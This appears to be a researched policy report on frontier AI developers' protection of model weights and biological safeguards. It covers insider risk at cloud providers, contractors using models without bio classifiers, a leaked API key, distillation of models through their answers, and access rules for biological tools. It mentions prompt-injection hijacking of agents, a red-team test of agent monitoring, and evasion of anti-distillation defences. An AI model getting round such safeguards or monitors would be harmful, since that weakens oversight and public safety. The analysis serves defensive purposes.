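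Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommends only about SL2 for biological risks but SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research, so the company evidently thinks higher levels are worth planning for. Its actual security against outsiders is probably well above SL2. Google rebuilt its internal network after an intrusion from China that it disclosed in January 2010, and stopped trusting computers merely because they were inside its offices. It also trains its models on its own chips in its own data centres. Its security against insiders appears weaker. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account over about a year. The files were not weights and were much smaller, so the kind of egress limit used for weights would have done little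 to stop him.

Microsoft promised more in its February 2025 framework. It said it would encrypt the weights of high-risk models and protect them against most cybercrime groups and insiders, which is close to SL3. For critical-risk models, it expects to need tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on bandwidth, as in the SL5 draft. Yet Microsoft has the worst public record of defending against states. In 2023, hackers linked to China read senior officials' email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, an American government body, investigated and concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. Microsoft has since tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. Any remaining weakness could also affect OpenAI, which runs many of its models on Microsoft's machines.

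Amazon's framework, also from February 2025, describes isolated networks, encrypted storage and specially designed servers for its own models. It doesn't specify a RAND security level. Like Microsoft, Amazon sells the same infrastructure to a competing developer, in this case Anthropic, so the security of that infrastructure affects Claude as well as Amazon's own models.

Meta's framework from the same month would restrict a model at its Critical threshold to a few experts, with protection against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The words "commercially practicable" allow Meta to decide that adequate protection costs too much. xAI's security target is more ambitious than Google DeepMind's target for biology, but xAI has published little about how it would meet that target. thezvi recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone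 there is responsible for safety. If xAI treated security the same way, nobody would have the job of refusing a colleague's request for the weights.

Among Chinese developers, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) makes the GLM models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* offers the opinion that GLM 5.3 is about as capable as Mythos 5. Z.ai lets anyone download the weights of its main models, so it only needs to protect them during training and testing, when it could still decide to hold a dangerous model back. The company signed an international commitment in Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework, but it has said very little publicly about how it guards unreleased models.

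### Do cloud companies' staff count as insiders?

Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider determines whether it has promised to stop people at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which are both its suppliers and its rivals, from stealing Claude. The definition covers any insider who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to "systems that process model weights".

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* starts from the premise that a developer's weights are only as safe as the machines they run on. It argues that Anthropic's commitment has a problem however "sophisticated insiders" is defined. If the term includes data-centre managers and executives, the commitment excludes people who work for Anthropic's rivals, which few readers of a promise to resist corporate espionage would guess. If it does not include them, Anthropic has promised to stop them,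 and the author doubts that it can. He estimated that hundreds of people had both the motive and the opportunity, though he allowed that the true number might be in the tens. He sent a version to Anthropic a month or two before publishing it.

An Anthropic employee who joined the public discussion read the exclusion more narrowly, as covering people with authorised access to the weights themselves, which few people at partner companies have. A worker who can touch the machines but has no permission to read the weights would then be in scope, and the employee believed that Anthropic was highly protected against such a person. The employee added that leaving an attacker out of scope does not mean tolerating the theft. But the employee had asked colleagues why the policy referred to systems rather than weights and still did not know, and also did not know every detail of how Anthropic had vetted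 its partners' controls.

The critic offered to bet on his interpretation and was 75% confident that a neutral judge would agree with him. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, he later described Anthropic's position as he understood it: ordinary staff at cloud companies are insiders, their executives are sophisticated insiders and therefore excluded, and a cloud company could not steal the weights without a very high chance of being caught. He thought this stretched the meaning of "insider" a long way but was "not wholly inconsistent".

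A participant who defended the cloud companies also argued that physical access to a server is very different from being able to read the data on it, and used Amazon's Nitro servers as the example. Amazon designed them so that none of its staff, however senior, can read customers' data, and the security consultancy NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claim. The critic answered that computer hardware has a long history of failing against people with unlimited physical access, and that Anthropic's own paper on confidential computing describes protections that today's data centres still lack.

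The defence is convincing against a single dishonest technician, who would have to defeat both the server's design and the cloud company's supervision. It is much less convincing against a team backed by management, because the cloud company designs the servers, writes their software and supervises the building. Anthropic's promise to resist corporate espionage is therefore believable for outside spies and lone cloud employees, but not for a cloud company that decided to steal the weights.

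OpenAI depends on its cloud providers in a similar way. Google, Amazon and Microsoft largely avoid this dependence when they run their own models, a structural advantage that their published frameworks do not show. Anthropic could state which people at its partners are in scope without revealing any security controls, and this would end most of the argument over wording.

### Narrower promises and planned upgrades

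The exclusion of sophisticated insiders took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Some critics inferred that Anthropic had been about to miss its own standard. No public evidence confirms that, and the company gave substantive reasons for the change. Still, a standard is less reassuring to outsiders when the company changes it about a week before having to meet it.

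Anthropic dropped a larger commitment in February 2026. GovAI explains that the old policy required the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the necessary protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0 of the policy removed this requirement, and SL4 is now only a recommendation to the industry. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary, Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that robust protection against states is not yet possible.

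Some critics had said all along that no company could keep the old promise and remain competitive. They were probably right, and a promise that nobody can keep does not protect model weights. But the promise did put pressure on Anthropic, because missing a deadline would have had consequences. Anthropic's remaining commitment is to follow its own industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

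Anthropic's main planned upgrade against state attackers is a set of research projects it calls "moonshot R&D", which look for unconventional ways to reach "unprecedented levels of security against the world's best-resourced attackers". On 2 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had launched the projects, which was an easy goal to meet, and replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the work itself. The more ordinary upgrades due in January and July 2027 would make theft from Anthropic harder but might not bring it to SL4.

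Anthropic describes the goals and dates in its roadmap as public targets against which it will grade itself, not hard commitments. Its recommendations to the industry go much further than its plans. It thinks a developer of models that could automate AI research should be able to prevent catastrophic misuse by malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

Attackers will probably improve in the meantime. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, found that AI lets attackers work faster and target more victims with fewer resources.

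### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues' December 2025 assessment is the most systematic comparison of developers' published policies. The best of the twelve companies scored about a third. The criteria cover four parts of risk management: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would still score only 52%, so nearly half of what the method requires was missing from every framework, including Anthropic's.

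Protecting the weights is only a small part of what the method covers. A developer's practice may differ widely from its promises, as Google DeepMind and xAI show. Judging by their security targets for biology, xAI should be the better protected of the two. But Google has spent more than fifteen years rebuilding its defences after a state broke in, and few security specialists would expect xAI to be more secure.

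None of the twelve companies was Chinese, and most of the frameworks have changed since. The scores are best used to find what a company has not committed to, and they cannot show which company's model would be easiest to steal.

### How far can outsiders check?

Outsiders can check very little of this. Customers can ask OpenAI and Anthropic for ordinary commercial security certificates, for which an auditor confirms that certain controls exist and operate as the company describes. The auditor does not judge whether those controls would stop a crime syndicate, let alone an intelligence agency. The public also cannot read the caveats that Anthropic redacted from its list of controls.

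Better checking is possible, because Anthropic has allowed it before. Anthropic showed METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, all the text redacted from its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the exercise found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by the time of the report. This test by one person with access produced more useful evidence than any framework score, though it covered monitoring and not the theft of weights.

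The August report did not get a comparable review. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, has had the power to request an outside review of any risk report. According to thezvi, it did not use that power in August, and he thinks it should next time.

A company's own review can miss a great deal even when its reviewers have full access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August Anthropic raised its February estimate of one risk from very low to low, because the earlier report had not considered the platforms its contractors used. thezvi reports that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, which the company noticed only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Neither failure involved weights, but both went unnoticed for some time inside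 a company that was looking for problems and willing to publish them. Other developers may have similar gaps that nobody has reported.

An outside reviewer would therefore need to see the company's systems as well as its list of controls, choose what to test, and be free to publish an overall judgement while keeping the details secret. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, called for something close to this on the day the *Financial Times* story appeared. According to The Jerusalem Post, he wanted independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems so that they could assess both the models and their safety measures. Anthropic's complaint about the RAND reviews was that the reviewers had no such access, which Anthropic could give them.

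## How can a biological capability leak without the weights being stolen?

A model can give dangerous biological information to the wrong person even if its weights never leave the developer's servers. Some people have access to models whose safety classifiers are loosened or switched off, either because their work requires it or because someone misconfigured a setting. Others collect enough of a model's answers to train a partial copy of it. The documents a developer writes to test models for dangerous capabilities can also be hazardous. An inspector who checked only the controls on the weights would miss all of these risks.

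### Users who are allowed past the guards

Guards that block dangerous biology also get in the way of people who make medicines. To produce a live vaccine, for instance, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Developers therefore exempt vetted users from the biological classifier guards. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), staff manually check whether an organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how well it protects information. Anthropic listed the abuse of exemptions among the ways a malicious person might get sustained help from a model, but judged it unlikely.

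Anthropic reported that by February 2026, one large life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. Even if only one in 10,000 people who passed vetting were dangerous, a programme of that size would include one such person on average.

Until November 2025, an exemption could cover a whole organisation. Anthropic now approves people in large organisations individually, and only if they demonstrably need an exemption, though it still reviews the organisation's security as a whole. Individual approval limits the damage from a stolen login, because most accounts at an exempt company no longer have unguarded access. In November 2025, Anthropic also began to consider whether an applicant's activities could substantially increase the risk of harm.

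Anthropic now asks a company's employees to show that they need unrestricted answers about biology, but its rule for government users is looser. Claude Gov runs on isolated networks for secret and top-secret work, and Anthropic is willing to serve it without classifier guards to any authorised user. Millions of Americans hold the necessary clearances, though far fewer presumably use the product. The isolated networks make it hard for outsiders to get access. A clearance is decent evidence that someone can keep secrets, but it does not show that they need unrestricted answers about biology.

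Vetting is weakest against a trusted scientist who later decides to do harm. The FBI concluded that a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, although a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the question. Someone with that career would pass almost any check, so a developer also has to monitor what exempt users do after it approves them.

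Newer access programmes loosen safeguards instead of removing them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the Life Sciences Verification Program, which the company developed with the American government. Approved professionals use Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development, and all its other safeguards stay on. The programme began with a few American organisations. This is a better design than a full exemption, since a vaccine researcher may need detailed virology but not help with a weapon.

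OpenAI has taken a similar approach with its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which lets selected institutions get more detailed answers on dual-use topics (those with both beneficial and harmful applications). The program still blocks help with weaponisation and monitors for abuse. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* gives the terms on which organisations can use its mainline models for biology. OpenAI directs those that need its most capable biological models to seek access to GPT-Rosalind, its life-sciences model.

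Applicants must verify their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and their research must fit their institution's mission. The terms also cover the customer's defences: channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. A customer that suspects misuse or unauthorised access must tell OpenAI within 24 hours.

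These terms rely heavily on the customer to catch a bad insider. That is sensible because a laboratory knows its staff better than OpenAI can, but a declaration on a form is weak evidence that the controls exist. Anthropic has published the approximate size of its exemption programme but redacted details of the vetting, whereas OpenAI's terms are public but don't include the number of users. Outsiders can't tell from this information which company's exempt users pose the greater risk.

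### Fifty thousand contractors without guards

The largest known gap in Anthropic's biological guards involved people who had not been through its exemption process. Developers pay contractors to talk to models and rate the answers, then use the ratings in training. From May 2025, when Anthropic's guards first went into service, until April 2026, they did not run on any traffic from the platforms these contractors used. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

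Outside vendors had vetted the contractors. Many of those vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB ...", according to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as quoted by The Next Web. CB-1 is Anthropic's lower threshold, which concerns people with only basic technical training. The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, not just rate a fixed set of answers. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

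The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It stopped the guards from blocking anything and the system from recording what the guards would have flagged. No alert reached a reviewer, and reviewers could find a dangerous exchange afterwards only by going back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message the contractors and other users of the platforms had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model rated 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

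| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same platforms | 757 | No reading reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming, in which people are paid to seek dangerous answers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

The readers found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both good and bad uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

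People read all 62 transcripts, so the result is reassuring for that group. It is less reassuring for the 378 red-teaming transcripts, because a malicious request there would look much like the assigned work. If five of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. The result also depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the right transcripts.

Short conversations are only partly reassuring, because a person can spread their questions over many of them. Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so one brief chat should not be enough, but the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each. When Anthropic argues for keeping customers' data, it points out that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. Reviewing transcripts one at a time is poorly suited to finding that pattern.

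I still think it's very unlikely that somebody used this gap to develop a weapon, because few people want one and fewer would look for help in a data-labelling job.

More importantly, Anthropic wrote that the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

The gap also led Anthropic to later raise its February 2026 risk rating from very low to low. That rating covered the risk that its models would contribute to known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same ones.

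### A key with too much access

In the second incident on the contractors' platforms, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a model without a person signing in. They then used models outside their assigned work. This access was possible for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, running without biological guards that could block an answer.

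Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 from an outside tip. It contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not reach any weights, customer data or core networks. thezvi reports that Anthropic also reviewed the logs, and he agrees that use for biological weapons is unlikely. He would worry more that someone had used the key to collect answers for training another model.

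The ninety-minute response was fast, but the exposure had already lasted weeks, and it ended because someone outside the company chose to report it. Stolen keys seem to keep working for a while in other cases too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who took AI keys from a victim's software suppliers and used one for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. That case did not involve biology, but a key belonging to an exempt laboratory would work in the same way. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch criminal markets for leaked keys, particularly those of organisations with exemptions.

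An exempt user's AI agent might also leak access if hostile text on a website tricked it into working for someone else. In *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that this route would give anyone serious help with a weapon. This is partly because criminals already have a strong motive to hijack agents for free computing, and no large operation of that kind is known to have succeeded. The argument is reasonable, but criminals do steal keys for free computing, which suggests that protecting keys should come first.

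### Controls that would have shortened both incidents

Both incidents lasted because a route to the models lacked safeguards and nobody was alerted. A developer can instead apply safeguards to every route to a capable model by default, unless a named person approves an exception with an end date. Setting up a new platform would then lead to blocked requests and complaints, which people notice quickly.

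A separate system should record what the guards flag, so that the setting that switches off the guards cannot also switch off the record. A developer can also test each route every day by sending a harmless request that the guards are set to block. If it gets through, the guards are off. Even a simple count of flags might have exposed Anthropic's gap, because some of the contractors were paid to ask dangerous questions, and zero flags from them should have looked wrong.

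Screening 50,000 contractors to the standard of an exempt scientist would be slow and expensive. Limiting what most of them can do with the model is cheaper. Someone who only compares two prepared answers does not need to converse freely with the model, and a contractor working on poetry does not need it to answer questions about virology. The developer can then reserve close screening for the smaller group whose work requires unguarded answers, and either do that screening itself or audit the vendor that does.

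Keys should expire within hours or days, work only from approved networks, and open only the models that a task requires. With these limits, a key issued for data labelling could not have opened Mythos Preview. Expiry helps less if the flaw that exposed one key also exposes its replacement, so the developer still needs to record how people use each key.

### Keeping records, and who may read them

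Anthropic could review the contractors' exchanges only because it still had the transcripts. Many business customers had zero data retention terms, under which Anthropic kept nothing. On 9 June 2026, it ended that option for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that it would keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Only a small set of approved reviewers could read them, normally after an automated system flagged a problem, and a tamper-proof log would record each reading.

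This was a change of emphasis from February, when Anthropic wrote that it was giving less priority to reviewing past traffic for biological misuse because the results had not been actionable enough.

The data retention requirement reduced customers' privacy. A drug company's questions may reveal an unpublished compound, and a law firm's may include privileged documents. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models, citing privacy rules such as the European Union's GDPR. Stored conversations can also be stolen. Those of exempt biologists would be especially sensitive, since they contain the answers that the guards are meant to block.

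Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise the company offered in September. The customer keeps the records in its own cloud account and can encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons capabilities and the use of stolen credentials. The customer receives any alerts, and its staff investigate them. According to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*, OpenAI had described similar technology the day before news of Anthropic's plan emerged.

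Sending misuse alerts to the customer works for a bank whose access key has been stolen, because the bank wants to know. It works less well for biology. If the person misusing the model is a senior scientist, the alert may go to a colleague who trusts them, or to someone who reports to them. If the organisation is a front, the alert warns the culprits. For users with loosened biological safeguards, the developer should at least be told that an alert occurred, even if it cannot read the conversation.

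The thirty-day retention limit is also short compared with the months Anthropic expects a weapons project to take. Flagged material can be kept longer, so the limit matters mainly when a plot's early questions looked innocent. While the new system was being introduced, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention. That is tolerable because Fable has strict biological safeguards, but it would be a poor arrangement for Mythos.

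### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them, without needing the original weights. A limit on outbound data designed to stop the theft of a two-terabyte weights file does not prevent this, because the answers leave as the service's normal replies.

In the American advisory of 8 September 2026 on this practice, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused the companies of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, over millions of interactions with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development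 strategy. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

"Core" may be too strong a word, because developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, and billions of tokens from American models can be only a small share of that. But a good worked answer late in training can teach a model far more than a page of ordinary web text, so the share by volume understates what the distillers gained.

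A distilled copy does not automatically inherit the original's protections. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, wrote in April 2026 that distilled models do not match the full capabilities of the originals, but that distillation lets their developers deliberately strip out security protocols. The classifiers that guard the original are not copied, as is also the case when weights are stolen, and the new model learns to refuse only if its developer trains it to.

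It is uncertain how much dangerous biological capability passes to the copy. The safeguards should block the worst answers before a distiller can record them, a protection that would be lost if the weights were stolen. But the copy could still learn general skills, such as planning experiments or finding mistakes, from harmless answers. Answers from an account without safeguards would be more dangerous still, which is why thezvi is right to worry about the contractors' key.

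Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it yields about 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on high-risk tests of coding, hacking or biology. A company with 10,000 exempt users would produce that many transcripts if each user had one conversation, so a developer cannot identify distillers by volume alone. The developer also has to check who its customers are, particularly since distillers often spread their requests over thousands of fake accounts.

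Anthropic's other defence is to make each transcript less useful for training. The text in which a model reasons towards an answer is especially valuable to a distiller. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown users a summary of that reasoning. For Fable 5 it added a second step, in which a smaller model shortens and rephrases the comments Claude writes between actions.

To measure the effect, Anthropic trained base models, which have had only their initial training, on real transcripts and then tested them. With the defences in place, the improvement from distillation fell clearly on coding and hacking, but the results on biology were mixed. One possible explanation is that a coding transcript is valuable largely for its steps, which a summary can hide, while more of the value of a biology answer is in the final text, which the customer sees. If so, better summaries will not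 help much with biology, and protection will depend mostly on the guards and the customer checks.

Anthropic called the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them, and in July 2026 the newer one applied only to Fable 5. Fable 5.1 closed off a publicly documented technique in September. Distillers are evidently interested in these models, since the only misuse case in Anthropic's September threat report that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model was distillation.

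### Test answers, unguarded versions and know-how

A developer that tests for biological danger produces hazardous material. Graders need a list of the details that a correct answer should contain, and for a dangerous question that list is a condensed version of the answer. The plans that volunteers write in uplift trials and the examples of harmful exchanges used to train the model's safeguards are sensitive for the same reason. All of these are small text files, so an egress limit would not slow their theft. Developers need to encrypt them, restrict access to a few people and set dates for deleting them.

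Anthropic offers outside hackers rewards for finding flaws in its safeguards. As a precaution, they must sign a non-disclosure agreement and work on a fixed set of eight biological questions through accounts that Anthropic can monitor.

Testers also use versions of a model that do not refuse harmful requests. Anyone with a login to such a version can ask it for dangerous biological information without stealing the weights, and someone who did steal them would not have to undo the refusal training. The developer therefore has to control who can query these versions as strictly as who can copy them, and should delete them when testing ends. Customers who adapt a model with their own data could also weaken its refusals. For its less capable models, Anthropic filters that data for harmful content and runs automated tests on the adapted model, with rare exceptions for low-risk work.

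Test material can also leak into the training data of later models. In its review of the August risk report, Claude pointed out that some evaluations had leaked this way and that the mechanism for excluding such data had failed repeatedly. A model that has seen a test may get a misleading score on it, and one that has seen the answers may have learned something its developer meant to withhold. In the case thezvi describes, filters for transcripts of models behaving deceptively had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing. A filter for biological tests could fail in the same way.

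A developer's knowledge of how to build and test models is even harder to contain. RAND's July 2026 framework adapts its earlier work on weights to protect algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. It has five insight security levels, each matched to a more capable attacker than the last. Each organisation decides which level its insights need.

The central principle is compartmentalisation, which means that few people and systems should hold a complete insight, and only those who need it for their work should have access. The first two security levels mostly extend ordinary company security. The third adds formal classification of information, controls on insiders, divided networks and checks on suppliers. At the fourth and fifth, a developer might need isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some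 of these measures could take years and government support to arrange.

RAND wrote the framework for insights that improve AI systems in general, but compartmentalisation also suits biological testing. The people who run a test rarely need the full answer list, and those who write the answers rarely need a model without refusals. Giving each group only what it needs limits what one dishonest employee could leak. Anthropic similarly describes certain weaknesses in its monitoring only in the unredacted risk report, to keep them out of search engines and future training data.

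Secrecy between teams reduces safety as well as speed. Anthropic attributed its repeated training on the deceptive transcripts partly to poor communication between teams about what the filters should remove. The contractors' platforms went without safeguards for eleven months, even though many people at the company understood the safeguards and many others understood the platforms. Stricter separation between teams would make it less likely that one person knew enough about both to notice the problem, so a developer that adopts it needs a small team that is allowed to see every team's work.

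## How can specialised biological tools and their training data be protected?

The controls in the earlier sections assume a company with a security team and one very large file to guard. Most specialised biological AI tools come from university research groups, which rarely have either. These groups also want other scientists to use their models, because that brings citations and grants. Most proposals for protecting these tools therefore focus much more on who should receive a copy than on how to prevent theft.

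### Small files, shared by custom

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey of 1,196 models, found that most have between tens of millions and a few billion weights. At two bytes each, 500 million weights take up one gigabyte. If an egress limit made a two-terabyte language model take 18.5 days to copy out, a one-gigabyte file would take about 13 minutes, and the transfer would look much like a laboratory's other daily transfers.

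Training costs are not much of a barrier either. Among the tools for which Epoch AI could estimate the computing used in training, the amount ranged from about a day on one AI chip to runs costing millions of dollars. Even the largest run used about a hundredth of the computing a leading language model needs, so a rule that applied only to the biggest training runs would miss these tools. Low costs also mean that publishing a model's code and training data can give others almost as much as publishing its weights, because a competent user can train an equivalent copy.

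The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes biological tools as typically open-weight. However, Epoch AI found published weights for only 23% of the models it surveyed, while 46% shared their training data and 58% shared the code for running the model. The 23% may be too low because the survey counted weights as open only when a paper explicitly stated that they were. Still, few developers keep control of their tools, since just 3.8% of the models were available only through a hosted service.

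This openness lets other scientists check results and build on them, and many journals and funders require it. In May 2026 Biohub (2026), an American research organisation, released a set of protein models to "researchers everywhere" to help them design medicines, among other uses. By contrast, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that much of drug companies' data and many of their tools are proprietary, so the greater concern is open work from universities and research institutes.

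Classifiers used to guard chatbots against misuse also work poorly for biological tools. People who ask a chatbot for help usually reveal something about their purpose, but a biological tool may receive only a string of letters representing a protein or a gene. Someone designing a vaccine and someone planning harm could enter the same string.

### Few tools have any safeguard

Epoch AI counted a safeguard only if a developer had taken a concrete step, such as removing dangerous sequences from the training data or restricting access. It searched three academic databases for models released since September 2024 and found about 34,000 papers. Language models then screened the papers and extracted details. Staff reviewed 72 notable models by hand and checked every entry that reported a safeguard.

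Only 3.2% of the models surveyed had a safeguard, and more than half of those were leading language models, which the survey also included. That works out at about 17 biology-specific tools with any safeguard, out of nearly 1,200. Around six of the 17 had filtered their training data, and only one screened requests or outputs during use. An earlier count of 375 tools also found safeguards on 3%, so there is no sign of improvement.

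The true figure is probably somewhat higher. Staff checked the entries that reported safeguards but not all the others, so safeguards that the software missed could have gone uncounted. Papers also wouldn't mention restrictions added after publication, and the survey provides little information about tools that drug companies keep private. But these errors would have to be enormous for safeguards to be common.

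Most biological tools don't need safeguards, so a low percentage of tools with safeguards exaggerates the problem. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises an assessment of 57 advanced tools that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. They rated 13 tools Red (high concern) and 15 Amber (to be assessed case by case), while the other 29 caused less concern. The share of worrying tools is presumably smaller among all biological tools, since the assessors chose advanced ones. However, eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source.

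### Matching access to risk

Managed access means giving different users different kinds of access according to the risk and their credentials. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) propose rules for deciding who may use which tool. They wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, after interviewing tool developers, funders and biosecurity specialists.

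A developer can give users a copy of the full model or host the model on its own servers, where any safeguards and monitoring stay in place. Carter and Butchello therefore ask for weaker credentials from users of a hosted tool than from people who want a copy.

| Risk level of the tool | Who may use a hosted version | Who may have the code, data and weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
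| 2 (low) | Anyone | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it |

Each step adds to the checks in the previous one. To count as identifiable and legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and an affiliation with an institution or group that has a plausible interest in such tools. Before accepting a user's reason, the developer verifies their identity more thoroughly, perhaps with a video call or an official document. It also looks for evidence that they belong to the scientific community, such as publications, and that they have completed any available safety training. For a specific project, the developer examines the plans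 and any grant documents, and may contact a colleague who knows about the work.

Carter and Butchello's example of a level 2 tool is a general model trained on a wide variety of protein or genome sequences, whose outputs nobody has tested in a laboratory. Anyone can use the model without a check if the group that built it hosts it. If a doctoral student wants her own copy, someone confirms her university email address and sends her a licence that allows her to share the model only with people who would pass the same check. The process might take five minutes. An amateur without a university address could still qualify by belonging to a relevant group or giving a reasonable explanation.

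The example given for level 4 is a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments on different variants. A vaccine researcher who wants to use the hosted version has to prove who she is, show that she works in science and explain why she needs it. If she wants the weights, she also has to document her project, and the developer may call her department to confirm it. Her licence forbids her to pass the model on. The developer could also let her use the weights only inside a protected system that prevents downloads.

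Before filling an order that resembles a dangerous pathogen, many DNA suppliers make stricter checks than even level 4 requires, often including written approval from the customer's biosafety officer. Carter and Butchello point out that the tools are only software and supply no physical material. That is a fair reason for lighter checks on a hosted tool but a less convincing one for a download, because a DNA supplier can check every order, whereas someone who downloads the weights needs approval only once.

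Each download also creates another copy that someone could steal. Suppose 20 laboratories hold a level 4 model and each has a 2% chance, chosen only for illustration, of leaking it in a given year. The chance that at least one copy leaks that year is about one in three. Universities vary a lot in how well they protect their computers, and the framework sets no security standard for the laboratories that receive weights. For level 4 tools, a developer should normally offer hosted access and allow downloads only in rare cases.

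Assigning the risk levels is harder than applying them. Developers compare their tool with a list of possible misuses, then consider whether it has learned from new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything known, and works across many organisms. The general model in the level 2 example works across many organisms, but seems to stay at level 2 because of a lack of laboratory testing. If another group tested it a month after its release, it might deserve a higher level, but hundreds of people could already have copies.

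### Checking the scientist or checking the design

Carter and Butchello mostly leave the checks to whoever distributes the tool. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose giving more of the checking to universities and other research institutions, drawing on the rules that require banks to identify their customers and look out for suspicious payments.

The proposal has three tiers, all of which apply to every user. In the first, a researcher applies for access through her institution, which confirms her identity and purpose and vouches for her. The tool's host decides which institutions to trust and can demand more of them for riskier tools. In the second, the host screens the designs the tool produces for similarities to known pathogens or harmful functions. In the third, the host monitors use over time for patterns that do not fit the user's declared research.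 A person must review the case before the host suspends anyone.

Feldman and colleagues rely on vetting because they think screening outputs works poorly in biology. The usual method compares a design with known threats, so it is much better at recognising close relatives of those threats than new ones. Nobody can yet predict reliably from a sequence whether it would cause disease. Screening also flags a lot of legitimate work, because vaccine developers have to study parts of viruses.

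They give the example of a tool that produces sequences resembling influenza proteins. If the user is developing an influenza vaccine, a reviewer can quickly approve the work. If the user says she is studying mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, the reviewer should ask more questions. The sequences may be identical in both cases, so the host can tell them apart only if it knows something about the user.

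This is a good argument for using screening to prompt a human review, but a weak reason to abandon screening, which Feldman and colleagues keep. Screening is also improving. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that upgraded software has detected some dangerous sequences that AI had altered.

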